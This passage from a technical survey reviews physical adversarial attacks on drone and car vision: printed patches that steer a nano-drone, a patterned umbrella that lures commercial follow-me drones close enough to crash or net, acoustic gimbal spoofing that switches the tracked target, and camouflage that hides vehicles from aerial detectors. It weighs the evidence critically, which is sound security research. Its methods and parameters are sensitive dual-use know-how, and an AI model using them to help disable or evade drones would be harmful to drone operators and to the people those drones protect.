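This is the only part of the method that deals with the closed loop. The patches come from separate still images, and their loss function does not represent what the victim will see next. The policy also assumes that every patch works perfectly. In the formal problem statement, the attacker's position depends on where the real person stands, but the policy that Hanfeld and colleagues implemented does not use the person's position, so it cannot respond when the person competes with the patch.

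Besides the network's parameters, the policy needs the rule the victim uses to turn a reading into a setpoint, the optical properties of the victim's camera, and the current positions of both drones. A laboratory can supply all of these, but an outsider would have to obtain or estimate each one and keep measuring the victim's position throughout the attack.

### Results on stored images

Before flying, Hanfeld and colleagues tested the patches by pasting them into stored images that they had not used to calculate the patches. On the low-precision version of the network that runs on the drone, one patch with fixed random placements gave a mean loss of 0.162. Optimising the patch and its placement together reduced this to 0.046. If the loss is read as a distance in metres, as the formula defines it, 0.046 is about 5 cm, which is smaller than the network's errors when it locates real people.

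The gain probably occurs because a network trained to find people tends to predict a person wherever something in the image looks like one. A patch on the left can therefore easily make the network predict a person on the left. With random placements, a patch on the right may have to produce that same prediction.

The slower searches added less. In the workshop paper, with one patch and two targets, the hybrid method's loss was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's. With two patches, these advantages shrank to 14% and 0.5%. Random restarts made the calculation take about 30 times as long as the joint method's in the first paper and 10 times as long in the second, so Hanfeld and colleagues came to prefer the joint method. The split and hybrid methods also use the held-back images to assign patches to targets, which makes their scores on those images slightly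 too favourable.

Further tests varied the number of targets from one to ten. Nine targets lay 1 m ahead in a grid of three heights and three sideways positions, and the tenth lay straight ahead at 2 m. The attack worked well with up to four targets and became less reliable beyond that. Three patches did much better than one, but five did only a little better than three. A single attacker drone, with a patch on each of its four sides, would therefore be enough in most cases.

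A patch can easily make the network report positions that were common in the training data, but rare positions are harder to produce. Losses rose when the false person had to appear more than half a metre above or below the camera. Palossi and colleagues had recorded their images from a cart with the camera between 1.20 and 1.45 m above the floor, so the training set contained few people that far above or below it. Targets on one side were also harder, because most people in the images stood on the other side. An attacker who wants control in three dimensions would therefore have the most trouble with height.

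The starting picture mattered as well. In the workshop paper, Hanfeld and colleagues began the calculation from three pictures of faces, a white sheet and random noise:

| Starting picture | Mean loss of the finished patch |
|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0.024 |
| Face 2 | 0.052 |
| Face 3 | 0.040 |
| White | 0.099 |
| Random noise | 0.053 |

They conclude that starting from a picture of a person improves the attack, but the evidence is mixed, since one of the three faces did no better than noise. An unoptimised face pasted in at a good position already shifted the network's output. Part of the effect may therefore come from simply showing the network a decoy, although the finished patches no longer looked human.

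### The flights

For the physical tests, Hanfeld and colleagues computed two patches for five targets and printed one on each side of a sheet carried by the attacker drone. They included 2,116 images from flights in their own lab in the calculation, so the patches were probably adapted to the room where they were tested. The pretrained network was public but its flight software was not, so the team wrote its own flight software for the victim drone.

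The attacker wanted the victim to move from side to side along a smooth curve, no more than 0.5 m from the centre, at a fixed height and a fixed forward position. Hanfeld and colleagues measured how far the victim was from the point on that curve where it should have been:

| Present in the flight space | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Victim and attacker drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
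| Victim, attacker drone and person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

With the attack, the error was 18% lower when no person was present and 40% lower when one was. The 40% reduction, which gave the lowest error in the table, came partly from a period when the attack was failing. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that in the second half of that experiment, the person drew the victim away from the attacker drone but happened to walk in a way that brought the victim closer to the attacker's path.

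The first row, the baseline with no attacker, has the same problem, because the victim's distance from the path depends on where the person walks. Palossi and colleagues avoided this in their own tests of the network. They marked footsteps on the floor, had people step on them to the beat of a metronome, and told them to ignore the drone, so that the runs could be compared. A similar test of the attack would repeat one walk with and without the attacker drone. Hanfeld and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

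The path was also very narrow for this purpose. Suppose that it was a sine curve with an amplitude of $A = 0.5$ m. A victim that hovered motionless at the centre would have a mean error of

$$\frac{2A}{\pi} \approx 0.32 \text{ m},$$

which is lower than any value in the table. A victim that copied the whole curve perfectly, but a quarter of a cycle late, would have a mean error of

$$\frac{2\sqrt 2\,A}{\pi} \approx 0.45 \text{ m}$$

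By this measure, a drone that stayed still would score better than one that followed the attacker slowly. The real curve may have had a different shape, but a motionless drone at its centre could never be more than 0.5 m off. The 0.47 m in the second row could therefore come from a victim that followed the attacker with a delay or from one that hardly responded. Telling these apart would require checking whether the victim's sideways movements matched the attacker's commands after a delay.

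PULP-Frontnet's normal errors make small differences even harder to interpret. When Palossi and colleagues flew a drone with it without an attack, the drone's median horizontal distance from its intended position was 0.41 m, and it was 0.26 m even when motion capture supplied the person's exact position. These are medians for a drone following a walking person, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a path reaching 0.5 m to each side is hardly wider than the drone's normal errors.

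Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the high errors to drag, saying the printed sheet caught so much air that the attacker drone could not move fast. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the victim can move continuously in one direction only if the attacker keeps up with it. If drag was the main cause, a stronger attacker drone would do better with the same patches. The flights do not test this explanation, and others are possible. For example, the patches may work less well in print than in digital form.

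The flights support the claim that a printed pattern on another drone can sometimes override a real person in the network's output and can probably pull the victim some way to the side. This is weaker than Hanfeld and colleagues' conclusion that they forced the victim onto the chosen path even with a person in view. They do not state how many flights each row of the table covers, and the standard deviations appear to describe how the error varied during flight rather than between repeated attempts. The attacker drone did not carry a blank sheet or an ordinary photograph of a person in any of the three experiments, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. They also did not test control over height and distance, which "full control" would have to include.

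Still, the attacker in this study chose a movement in advance, tried to cause it with a physical object, and measured where the vehicle went. Most of the car experiments described earlier did not do all three. Sato and colleagues' road patch had much stronger results, but their real car never drove over a printed patch.

### Work since 2023

The group appears to have published no further flights with the patches. PULP-Frontnet, the network it attacked, is still in use. *Adaptive Deep Learning for Efficient Visual Pose Estimation aboard Ultra-low-power Nano-drones* (2024) counts it and its variants among the few networks that have estimated a person's position in real time aboard a nano-drone.

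*Training on the Fly* (2024) starts with the same network, but its drone continues to train itself after deployment. That could make a white-box attack harder, because the drone's parameters would gradually move away from the published ones the attacker used, and the patch would have to transfer from the old network to the new one. The protection may be small, since two networks with a common origin are likely to share many weaknesses, and neither study tests it.

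The closest later work, by Xie and colleagues, also uses a printed pattern to move a drone that follows people. The person being followed carries the pattern on an umbrella, so the attacker needs no second aircraft and can easily stay in view.

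## Do attacks work on drones that people can buy?

Two teams have attacked the person-following function of commercial drones. At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xie and colleagues reported using a patterned umbrella to draw three consumer models closer. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to make an unnamed model track the wrong person. Each attack had some success on every drone flown, but the teams made only about ten flights per drone.

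### How a shrinking box pulls a drone closer

As described earlier, a follow-me drone judges distance by the size of its tracking box. In a simple camera model, an object of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears $fs/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ depends on the lens. Suppose the drone starts at distance $d_0$ from a person of height $s_h$, who then hides behind an umbrella of height $s_u$. The pattern makes the network put its box around only a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's height. The drone flies forward until the box regains its original height:

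$$\frac{r f s_u}{d} = \frac{f s_h}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

If the umbrella is as tall as the person and the box shrinks to half its height, the drone stops at half the distance. Xie and colleagues use heights in this derivation but measure shrinkage by area in their tests. Halving the area leaves 71% of the height, so the drone would stop at 71% of its original distance.

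A constant fraction therefore pulls the drone only so far. To bring it from 12 m to 0.5 m, the box would have to shrink to about a twenty-fourth of the umbrella's height. Xie and colleagues' solution, progressive distance-pulling, is a pattern that makes the fraction fall as the drone approaches. They took aerial video of a person with an umbrella, zoomed in to imitate the view from a series of shorter distances, and added a computer model of the patterned umbrella to each view. In simplified form, they then looked for the pattern $A$ that solves

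$$\min_A \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\|b_t - \bar b_t\| - w \log c_t\big)\Big]$$

At stage $t$ of the approach, $b_t$ is the network's box, $\bar b_t$ is the small box the attacker wants, and $c_t$ is the network's confidence. The weight $w$ sets how much confidence matters, since a drone may ignore a low-confidence box. The average covers random changes in angle and light, as in expectation over transformation.

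This calculation includes the later views that a successful attack would produce. The calculation for Sato and colleagues' road patch also includes them, but the one for the flying patches does not.

Without progressive pulling, the pattern computed against MixFormer, one of the tracking networks, resembles a standing person, and the network's box stays on that figure at every distance. Progressive pulling produces a nested pattern whose finer details become visible as the camera approaches, so the box keeps shrinking relative to the umbrella.

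### Results on recorded video

Xie and colleagues tested the patterns on MixFormer, a transformer, and on three versions of SiamRPN, which uses an older convolutional design. A video frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, covered no more than a set share of the umbrella's area and had at least a set confidence. The final score averages the success rate over nine limits for area and nine for confidence. A box that always covered half the umbrella with full confidence would score five ninths, or 56%.

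For comparison, the team pasted a photograph of the tracked person onto the umbrella, at the size that worked best.

| Pattern on the umbrella | Familiar person and place | New place | New person | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a person | 36.0% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Computed, without progressive pulling | 33.9% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Computed, with progressive pulling | 53.6% | 61.8% | 56.6% | 34.0% |

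The columns use different videos, so scores are comparable only within a column. The progressive pattern beat the photograph in all four columns, and its advantage was greatest when the person was new. An attacker can therefore prepare one umbrella without knowing who will carry it or where. The computed pattern without progressive pulling, the kind used in the later flights, did slightly worse than the photograph.

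### A drone carried by hand

To test the feedback between distance and box size, Xie and colleagues built their own follow-me drone and computed patterns with full knowledge of its tracking network. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it. The operator stopped when the box regained its original size, which showed where a flying drone should have stopped. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, using the same person and location as in their training videos.

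From every starting distance, the two progressive patterns, one for MixFormer and one for a version of SiamRPN, brought the drone to within 0.5 m, which the four ordinary patterns never did. This is good evidence for the explanation above that the drone stops when the fraction is constant and keeps moving when it falls.

The team also counted how often the drone came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, and within 6 m, the range of an attack that projects light into a drone's stereo cameras. Almost every result was 100%, and the lowest was 85.7%. The 9 m result means little, because any trial that started between 6 and 9 m away met the condition before the attack began. Carrying the drone also leaves out the tilting, blur and overshoot of real flight.

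### Flights with three commercial drones

The team tested each commercial drone in ten real flights, without knowledge of its tracking software. An observer walking beside the flight path used marks on the ground to estimate the horizontal distance, which the team combined with the drone's altitude.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
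| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

Xie and colleagues call the last column the crash rate because at 0.5 m a person can hit the drone with the umbrella. Some of the drones also collided with the umbrella at speed. In a separate demonstration, the team drew the Mini 4 Pro close and caught it with a net gun.

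A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen shows the attack worked as intended. The tracking box sat on a small part of the pattern while the drone flew forward at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough.

The flights did not test a photograph of a person as a control. The pattern that worked looks like a small standing figure, and on the MixFormer network it was computed for, patterns of this kind scored 42.0%, compared with 46.3% for photographs. The commercial drones may have followed the figure because it looked like a person further away. In that case, an attacker might need little or no knowledge of neural networks. The flights show that a printed umbrella can draw these drones in, but not how much computing the pattern for a neural network contributed.

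Xie and colleagues suspect that the Neo and the HoverAir crashed more easily because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of tracking. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it cannot check its camera against another sensor.

The starting distances offer a simpler explanation. A pattern that reduces the distance to a quarter brings a drone from 2 m to 0.5 m, which counts as a crash, but from 12 m only to 3 m. Even if all three drones had identical software, the same pattern could crash the two small ones and leave the Mini 4 Pro 3 m away. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have to start all three drones at the same distance, but the Neo and the HoverAir have factory-set distances.

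The success rates are also uncertain because each drone had only ten flights. If six out of ten attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The difference between the Neo's 60% and the HoverAir's 80% is only two flights.

### Stronger pulling or better transfer

The only printed umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had the human-shaped pattern computed against MixFormer without progressive pulling. UC Irvine (2026), the team's university, mentions progressive pulling in its announcement of the commercial results, but the team did not test it on those drones.

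Progressive pulling raised patterns' average score on the network they were computed for from 33.9% to 53.6%, but lowered their average on other networks from 13.1% to 4.0%. This is probably because any network trained to track people responds to something that looks like a person, whereas the nested pattern exploits details of one network. An attacker who knows the drone's software can aim for a crash from a long distance, but one who doesn't know it does better with a cruder pattern that pulls the drone less far.

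The MixFormer pattern without progressive pulling transferred best, with an average score of 18.2%. Another possible reason, given by Xie and colleagues, is that attacks computed on transformers tend to transfer better than those from convolutional networks. The failed umbrellas came from convolutional networks and also looked less like people, so the flight results are not enough to separate the two explanations.

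### Turning the camera with sound

Li and colleagues attack the gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. A gyroscope on the camera measures rotation, and the motors turn the camera to compensate. Sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny vibrating part inside the gyroscope, which then registers rotation that isn't happening. The electronics sample this vibration too slowly to follow it, so they record a much slower swing, just as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The motors then move the camera to compensate for this false swing.

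A camera that swings back and forth soon returns to its target. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the timing of the sound whenever the movement starts to reverse, so that the camera drifts mainly in one direction. Errors in a constant direction have far more effect than alternating errors, as in the earlier hovering example.

The drift matters because a tracker relies on the target staying near its previous position in the image. If the camera turns quickly, a second person can appear in that position, and the tracker may follow them instead. The attacker observes the drone and both people with separate sensors, runs a substitute tracker, and keeps recalculating which camera movement is most likely to cause a switch. The resulting images are genuine views of the scene, so this is a sensor attack rather than an adversarial example in the usual sense. The attack also worked on a tracker that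 uses no neural network.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Hijacking Attacks on UAV Follow-Me Systems in Realistic Scenarios*, raised the success rate of an attack on follow-me drones from 47% to 95% by exploiting inaccurate sensor measurements and unstable gimbals.

*Banshee* simulated five trackers and two gimbals, using measurements from commercial drones. The tracker switched to the wrong person or vehicle in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%, a total of 93.6%. The same team's conference poster, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, gives 98.3% in its abstract but 96.1% in its text. The full paper is the better source because it describes the trials behind its figures.

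The switches are stronger evidence than the total, because a tracker can lose its target without an attack. In simulated gusty wind with no attack, one tracker lost its target in 75% of trials but never switched to the wrong one. Under attack, trackers designed to be more robust often switched more. DaSiamRPN, which is meant to ignore similar-looking objects, switched in more than 90% of trials, compared with less than 60% for the simple motion-based tracker SORT. Li and colleagues explain that a robust tracker keeps following something after the camera moves, and in these trials it often followed the wrong person.

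The team also ran 110 physical trials, and reports that the tracker switched targets in 79.1% of them and either switched or lost its target in 95.5%. (The individual results average 94.5% for the second figure, a difference of one trial.) In 100 of these trials, the drone stood on a bench and its camera fed one of the five research trackers. Only the other ten tested a flying drone with its built-in tracker, which switched targets in six trials and lost its target in two.

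In the flight trials, the drone hovered about 5 m above the ground with the sound source attached to its gimbal, so an attacker using this setup would need access to the drone beforehand, for example during maintenance. Li and colleagues conclude from their bench trials that physical access is unnecessary, because a loudspeaker that did not touch the drone worked just as well. But that loudspeaker was only about 10 cm from the gimbal. They suggest that stronger sound sources or lasers could work from more than 100 m, but they did not test this.

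The trials measured which person the tracker selected, but not where the drone flew next. A drone steered by its tracker would presumably follow the wrong person, but the umbrella flights are better evidence that an attack can change how a drone moves.

### Commercial drones and commercial cars

Attacks have succeeded more often on commercial drones than in the largest test of commercial cars:

| | Umbrella, Xie and colleagues | Sound, Li and colleagues | Altered signs, Wang and colleagues |
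|---|---|---|---|
| Products tested | 3 drones | 1 drone in flight | 4 car models |
| Products affected | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Measure of success | The drone comes within a set distance | The tracker selects the wrong person | The car does not display a real sign |
| Reported success | 60–80% at the largest distance tested for each drone | 60%, or 80% including lost targets | 6.67% of combinations |
| Access needed | A printed object in view | A device attached to the drone | A printed object in view |

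The percentages for the umbrella and the signs are calculated differently. Wang and colleagues included every pattern they tried on cars, while the drone figures cover only the umbrella that worked. Xie and colleagues computed patterns against four networks. If they tried one umbrella per network on all three drones, 3 of 12 combinations had an effect, or 25%. That is still higher than the 6.67% (2 of 30) for cars, but much closer to it than the umbrella's 60–80%.

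The umbrella affected a wider range of products than the car attacks but was less reliable on each. The best umbrella failed in two to four flights out of ten, whereas any car attack that worked did so in all three runs. The researchers' skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since Wang, Xie, Sato and Chen worked on both studies.

An attacker has more time to fool a follow-me drone than to fool a car's sign recognition. A car passes a sign within seconds, and in most of the tested models a single correct detection was enough for the system to remember the sign. A follow-me drone keeps its camera on the attacker for as long as tracking works, often from a few metres away.

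A tracker's memory may even help the person with the umbrella. Trackers like those Xie and colleagues studied search for the target only near its last known position, so once the box moves onto the umbrella's pattern, the next search starts there. In their recorded test, the box stayed on the umbrella even when another person walked past. If commercial trackers search in the same way, the kind of memory that helps cars avoid missing a sign would keep a drone tracking a false target.

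The drone tests also measured a more serious effect, because the umbrella moved the aircraft while the altered signs only removed a symbol from a display. A closer comparison would test attacks on a car function that keeps a set distance from a moving target, such as the vehicle ahead. The results are strong evidence that follow-me tracking on these drones is easy to mislead, but weak evidence that commercial drones in general are easier to attack than commercial cars.

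The choice of drones also limits the findings. In *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, a 2026 article on Military.com, Xie says the team chose three leading consumer models with significant market share. All three follow people at short range, as consumer drones typically do. By contrast, Xie and colleagues cite a police drone that can read a licence plate from about 250 m and track a vehicle from 4.8 km. Some of their patterns still affected trackers at 30–40 m in recorded video, far short of those distances.

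### Who benefits

UC Irvine acknowledges that the umbrella could help someone being stalked by a drone or someone trying to evade the police. A stalking victim could bring down the drone and perhaps identify its pilot from the flight records. A suspect could capture a police drone, and someone crossing a border could disable a patrol drone. Xie and colleagues call the technique an attack only for convenience, since the person using it may be defending their privacy.

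The tests fit the stalking case better, because a stalker is likely to use a consumer drone and fly it fairly close. But the victim would need to be carrying the right umbrella, and pulling the drone closer brings its rotors near the victim. A suspect who expects surveillance has more reason to prepare, but the drone may stay much further away. No one has tested how much the attack would help either group in practice.

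An umbrella is easy to carry without attracting attention. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, about 79% did not find it abnormal to use one on a dry day, and only ten picked the patterned one as the most suspicious of nine umbrellas. Police officers who knew about the attack might answer differently.

The sound attack is less useful to a stalking victim, who would have no chance to attach a device to the drone. Li and colleagues describe two uses for the attack. A thief could make a drone follow them instead of its owner, or someone under surveillance could make the drone follow another person, who may have nothing to do with the surveillance.

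Both teams informed the manufacturers before publication. Xie and colleagues contacted DJI and HoverAir, and Li and colleagues' vendor asked them not to name its products. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". DroneXL doubts that a simple software patch could fix the problem, because it comes from how these drones use their cameras to judge distance.

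Xie and colleagues released their code and data to support further security research. Li and colleagues released simulation code but withheld the software and hardware details that would directly enable the acoustic attack. Withholding such details makes an attack harder to copy, but it also makes the results harder for other researchers to check on a real drone.

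## What must a physical attack cope with on the road and in the air?

An umbrella stays in view of a follow-me drone, but other drones may never fly past a printed pattern at all. A car passes fixed signs with its camera at a nearly constant height. These differences change what an attacker needs:

| Requirement | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Place for the pattern | A sign, the road surface, a billboard or another vehicle | Another drone, the person being followed, a wall or the ground |
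| Victim's path | The lane makes it predictable | Hard to predict, unless the drone follows someone or repeats a route |
| Directions of view | A narrow range, mostly from the front | Any side and many heights, with a camera that may tilt |
| Time in view | A few seconds for a sign | Seconds for a fixed pattern, longer for one that moves with the drone |
| Wind and vibration | Little effect on a rigid sign | Wind bends a carried sheet, and fast turns blur the image |
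| Light and weather | Sun, shade, rain and headlights | Sun, shade and weather, often over a longer distance |
| Concealment | Drivers and pedestrians pass close by | Few people see a car's roof, but a second drone is conspicuous |
| Safe testing | A closed road or test track | An indoor arena or permission to fly outdoors |

### Size in the image

A pattern must cover enough pixels for its details to reach the network. In the pinhole model, the simplest description of a camera, an object of width $W$ at distance $d$ has a width in the image of

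$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the image is $N$ pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle $\varphi$, then $f = N / (2\tan(\varphi/2))$. The values below are illustrative and don't describe particular products.

| Camera | Focal length | Object | Distance | Width in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels, 60° view | 1,663 pixels | 0.75 m sign | 30 m | 42 pixels |
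| 1,920 pixels, 60° view | 1,663 pixels | 0.75 m sign | 10 m | 125 pixels |
| 160 pixels, 65° view | 126 pixels | 0.2 m patch | 1 m | 25 pixels |
| 160 pixels, 65° view | 126 pixels | 0.2 m patch | 3 m | 8 pixels |

If the patch is square, it covers about 630 pixels at 1 m but only about 70 at 3 m. To look as wide at 3 m as the sign does at 30 m, it would have to be 1 m wide, which is a lot for a small drone to carry.

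The cause of this disadvantage is the camera, not flight. In the 1,920-pixel image, the same 0.2 m patch would be 111 pixels wide at 3 m. An attacker has more pixels to work with against a drone that films in high resolution, unless its software shrinks the image before the network receives it.

### Known and unknown paths

An attacker can predict roughly where a car's camera will be from the car's lane, and can compute the pattern for those views. But the attack has little time to work, because a car at 50 km/h covers the last 30 m before a sign in 2.2 seconds.

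A drone's route is harder to guess. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, measured how much it helps an attacker with a fixed patch to know the route. Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement by comparing consecutive images. Software links these small movements together to work out the vehicle's position, which is useful between tall buildings, where GPS is unreliable. Errors in the individual movements can therefore add up. The team looked for a patch that makes this quantity large:

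$$\Big\| q\Big(\prod_t \hat\delta_t\Big) - q\Big(\prod_t \delta_t\Big) \Big\|^2$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the true movement between two images and $\hat\delta_t$ is the network's estimate of it when the patch is in view. The product links the movements, and $q$ extracts the final position. The attack is untargeted.

In a simulated city, the team put a 30 m square patch on the side of a building, like a huge advertisement, about 50 m from where the drone started. The camera had a 640-pixel-wide image and an 80° view, so by the pinhole formula the patch was about 229 pixels wide and filled 18% of the image. The drone flew 100 routes of about 10 m each:

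| Pattern on the wall | Position error after 10 m, as a share of the distance travelled |
|---|---|
| No adversarial pattern | about 26% |
| A separate patch for each known route | 103% |
| One patch for all routes, tested on the same routes | 80% |
| One patch, tested on routes from new starting positions | 61% |

The attack added less than half as much error when the attacker didn't know the route. Patch size also mattered, as an 18.75 m square patch produced an error of only 31% on new routes, hardly more than with no attack.

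Nemcovsky and colleagues also let the odometry guide a simulated drone in a closed loop. After 45 m, the error was 71% of the distance travelled with the attack and about 63% without it, so the result is weak evidence about drones that navigate well. In a test with real images, a small drone filmed a screen in an indoor arena. The team inserted the patch digitally into the recordings, so it did not affect the flight. The error rose from about 15% to 19%.

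Cars can use the same kind of software. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues use an inconspicuous patch to attack visual SLAM, which builds a map while locating the vehicle on it. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori simulate a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction to mislead a car's visual odometry.

An attacker who moves the pattern along with the victim does not need to predict the victim's route, but must keep the pattern in view of a moving camera.

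### Tilt and blur

A multirotor tilts to accelerate. To accelerate horizontally at $a$ without changing height, it has to tilt by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}, \qquad g = 9.81 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

if air resistance is ignored. On a drone whose camera is fixed to its body, an object straight ahead then moves up or down in the image by $f\tan\theta = fa/g$ pixels.

Accelerating at 3 m/s² tilts the drone by 17°, which shifts the image by 38 pixels on the small camera above. PULP-Frontnet's images are 96 pixels high, so this shift would move a patch at the centre most of the 48 pixels to the edge. An attack that makes such a drone accelerate hard can therefore push its own pattern out of view.

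When a drone accelerates sideways, its camera image rotates. Hanfeld and colleagues left rotation out of their patch placement calculation, so it doesn't fully cover a victim drone that moves sideways quickly. Many larger drones avoid most of this problem by using a gimbal to keep the camera level.

Fast turns also blur the pattern. If a camera turns at 60° per second and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, a distant object smears across about 17 pixels in the 1,920-pixel image and about one pixel in the 160-pixel image. A 17-pixel smear is 40% of the width of the sign at 30 m. A high-resolution camera captures more of the attacker's pattern, but a fast turn can remove much of that extra detail.

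### The view from above

The best measurements of how height and angle affect an attack come from research on hiding vehicles in aerial images. The results are evidence about whether a pattern still works when seen from the air. They don't show whether it could change a drone's course, because the networks in these studies don't steer the drone.

In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) photographed vehicles from heights of 50, 70 and 90 m and digitally pasted patches 50, 40 and 30 pixels wide, respectively, onto their roofs. By the pinhole formula, a real patch 50 pixels wide at 50 m would be 36 pixels wide at 70 m and 28 at 90 m, so the test slightly favoured the attacker at the greater heights.

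The table gives each detector's mean average precision, out of 100, with a patch computed for that detector. Without a patch, all three scored between 91 and 99 at every height.

| Detector | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.5 | 29.0 | 51.1 |
| DETR | 50.7 | 73.9 | 87.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 33.7 | 10.0 | 74.5 |

All the attacks were weakest at a height of 90 m, although the one on YOLOv8 worked best at 70 m. Patches of random noise never brought a score below 90, so the computed pattern caused most of the drop in scores. Patches also worked less well at greater heights on detectors they weren't made for. The patch for YOLOv8 lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 51.1 at 50 m but only to 92.4 at 90 m.

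A patch's effect depends on more than its size in pixels. A 30-pixel patch left YOLOv8 with a score of 84.2 at 50 m, 39.9 at 70 m and 74.5 at 90 m. At 50 m the patch covered a smaller part of the car, which may be why it had so little effect there.

Height also limits the detail an attacker can use. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, count how many dots of the pattern fall within one camera pixel:

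$$\rho = \frac{Rg_s}{s}$$

$R$ is the number of dots across the decal, $s$ is its width, and $g_s$ is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a 2 m decal with 256 dots across and pixels that each cover 5.6 cm, $\rho$ is about 7. The simulated camera's pixels cover that much ground at a height of about 40 m. The camera averages roughly 50 dots into each pixel, so the attacker has to rely on coarse shapes.

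Viewing angle matters too. The team computed its decals for views within 8° of straight down and tested them on SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel of an image. The printable decal hid the vehicle in 41.7% of 24 simulated pictures taken from directly above. It succeeded in only 12.7% of the full test set, which included views up to 70° from vertical, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. The two sets differ in more than angle, but the drop is consistent with the geometry, since a flat decal seen from 70° off vertical appears about a third of its length in one direction.

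Shrestha and colleagues also computed a separate decal for each of the same 24 pictures, and these decals hid the vehicle every time. They had a further advantage because the calculation ignored distortions from printing. Even so, the gap shows how much an attacker loses when one pattern has to work on many vehicles and from many positions. An attacker has the same problem when designing a pattern to fool a drone that can approach from anywhere.

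Covering the whole vehicle may help. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), a simulated car with grass-like camouflage was harder to detect at every camera height from 12 to 30 m. The camouflage cut detectors' average precision from 0.22 to 0.03 at 12 m and from 0.37 to 0.16 at 30 m. These heights are all below the lowest in Sun and colleagues' test, so the two results don't conflict.

Even full camouflage leaves some parts uncovered. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested simulated cars from all sides and from 0° to 60° above the horizontal, and identified exposed tyres as a strong cue for detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) applies camouflage to clothing, which must keep working as a drone's movement continuously changes the wearer's size and angle in the image.

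### Light and weather

Ink can only reflect the light that falls on it. Nemcovsky and colleagues describe a printed pixel's appearance as

$$I = I_0 + P(I_1 - I_0),$$

where $P$ is its intended brightness, from 0 to 1, and $I_0$ and $I_1$ are the brightness of black and white print at that spot. In dim light the gap between $I_0$ and $I_1$ narrows, and the pattern loses contrast. For the indoor recordings, the supplement to *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* explains that the team estimated both limits from printed markers in each frame.

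An early outdoor test found that shade made little difference to how well adversarial patches worked. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 m on car roofs. They filmed one site from a building at a height of 40 m and another from a drone at 60 m, then measured how much the patches reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present.

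At the first site, the reduction for a parked grey car was about 75% in both sun and shade. For a parked white car, it was 72% in sun and 80% in shade. The patches still worked when the cars moved, with reductions of 66% and 71%. At the second site, the reductions for three parked cars ranged from 25% to 79%. The sites differed in more than height, so these figures can't isolate the effect of height.

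Part of the reduction may come just from covering the roof. In digital tests, random patterns lowered confidence by 29% at the first site and 51% at the second. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for the outdoor tests, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern added there.

They also tried to prepare the patches for bad weather by adding simulated rain, snow, fog and fallen leaves to the training images. This made the patches less effective, even on test images with simulated weather. At the first site, confidence on those images fell by 56% with weather training and 62% without it. They had no explanation for this and didn't test the printed patches in real rain or snow.

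### Staying unnoticed

A patch on a car's roof is harder to see from the street than a sticker on a stop sign, but a person watching a drone's video may notice it.

Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, disguised their patches by colouring them like sand or grass. For one detector, they set the score on unaltered images to 100. A conventional adversarial patch lowered it to 4.9 and a sand-coloured one to 5.5, so the disguise weakened the attack very little. But a random patch lowered the score to 11.4, so most of the effect didn't depend on the computed pattern.

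Random patches had almost no effect in Sun and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the team trained its detectors on images from the same collection, while Kong and colleagues used detectors trained on other collections. A detector less familiar with the view from above may be easier to disturb with any object on the roof.

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, measured how much practical limits weaken an attack that camouflages a whole vehicle. Using realistic computer-generated images, they calculated the share of detected vehicles that the camouflage hid from the detector, minus any that it newly revealed.

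| Camouflage | Success |
|---|---|
| No limits | 70.0% |
| Blocks about 15 cm wide | 63.8% |
| Windows and some other parts left clear | 44.4% |
| Blocks, a few fixed colours and clear windows | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in a few fixed colours | 20.2% |

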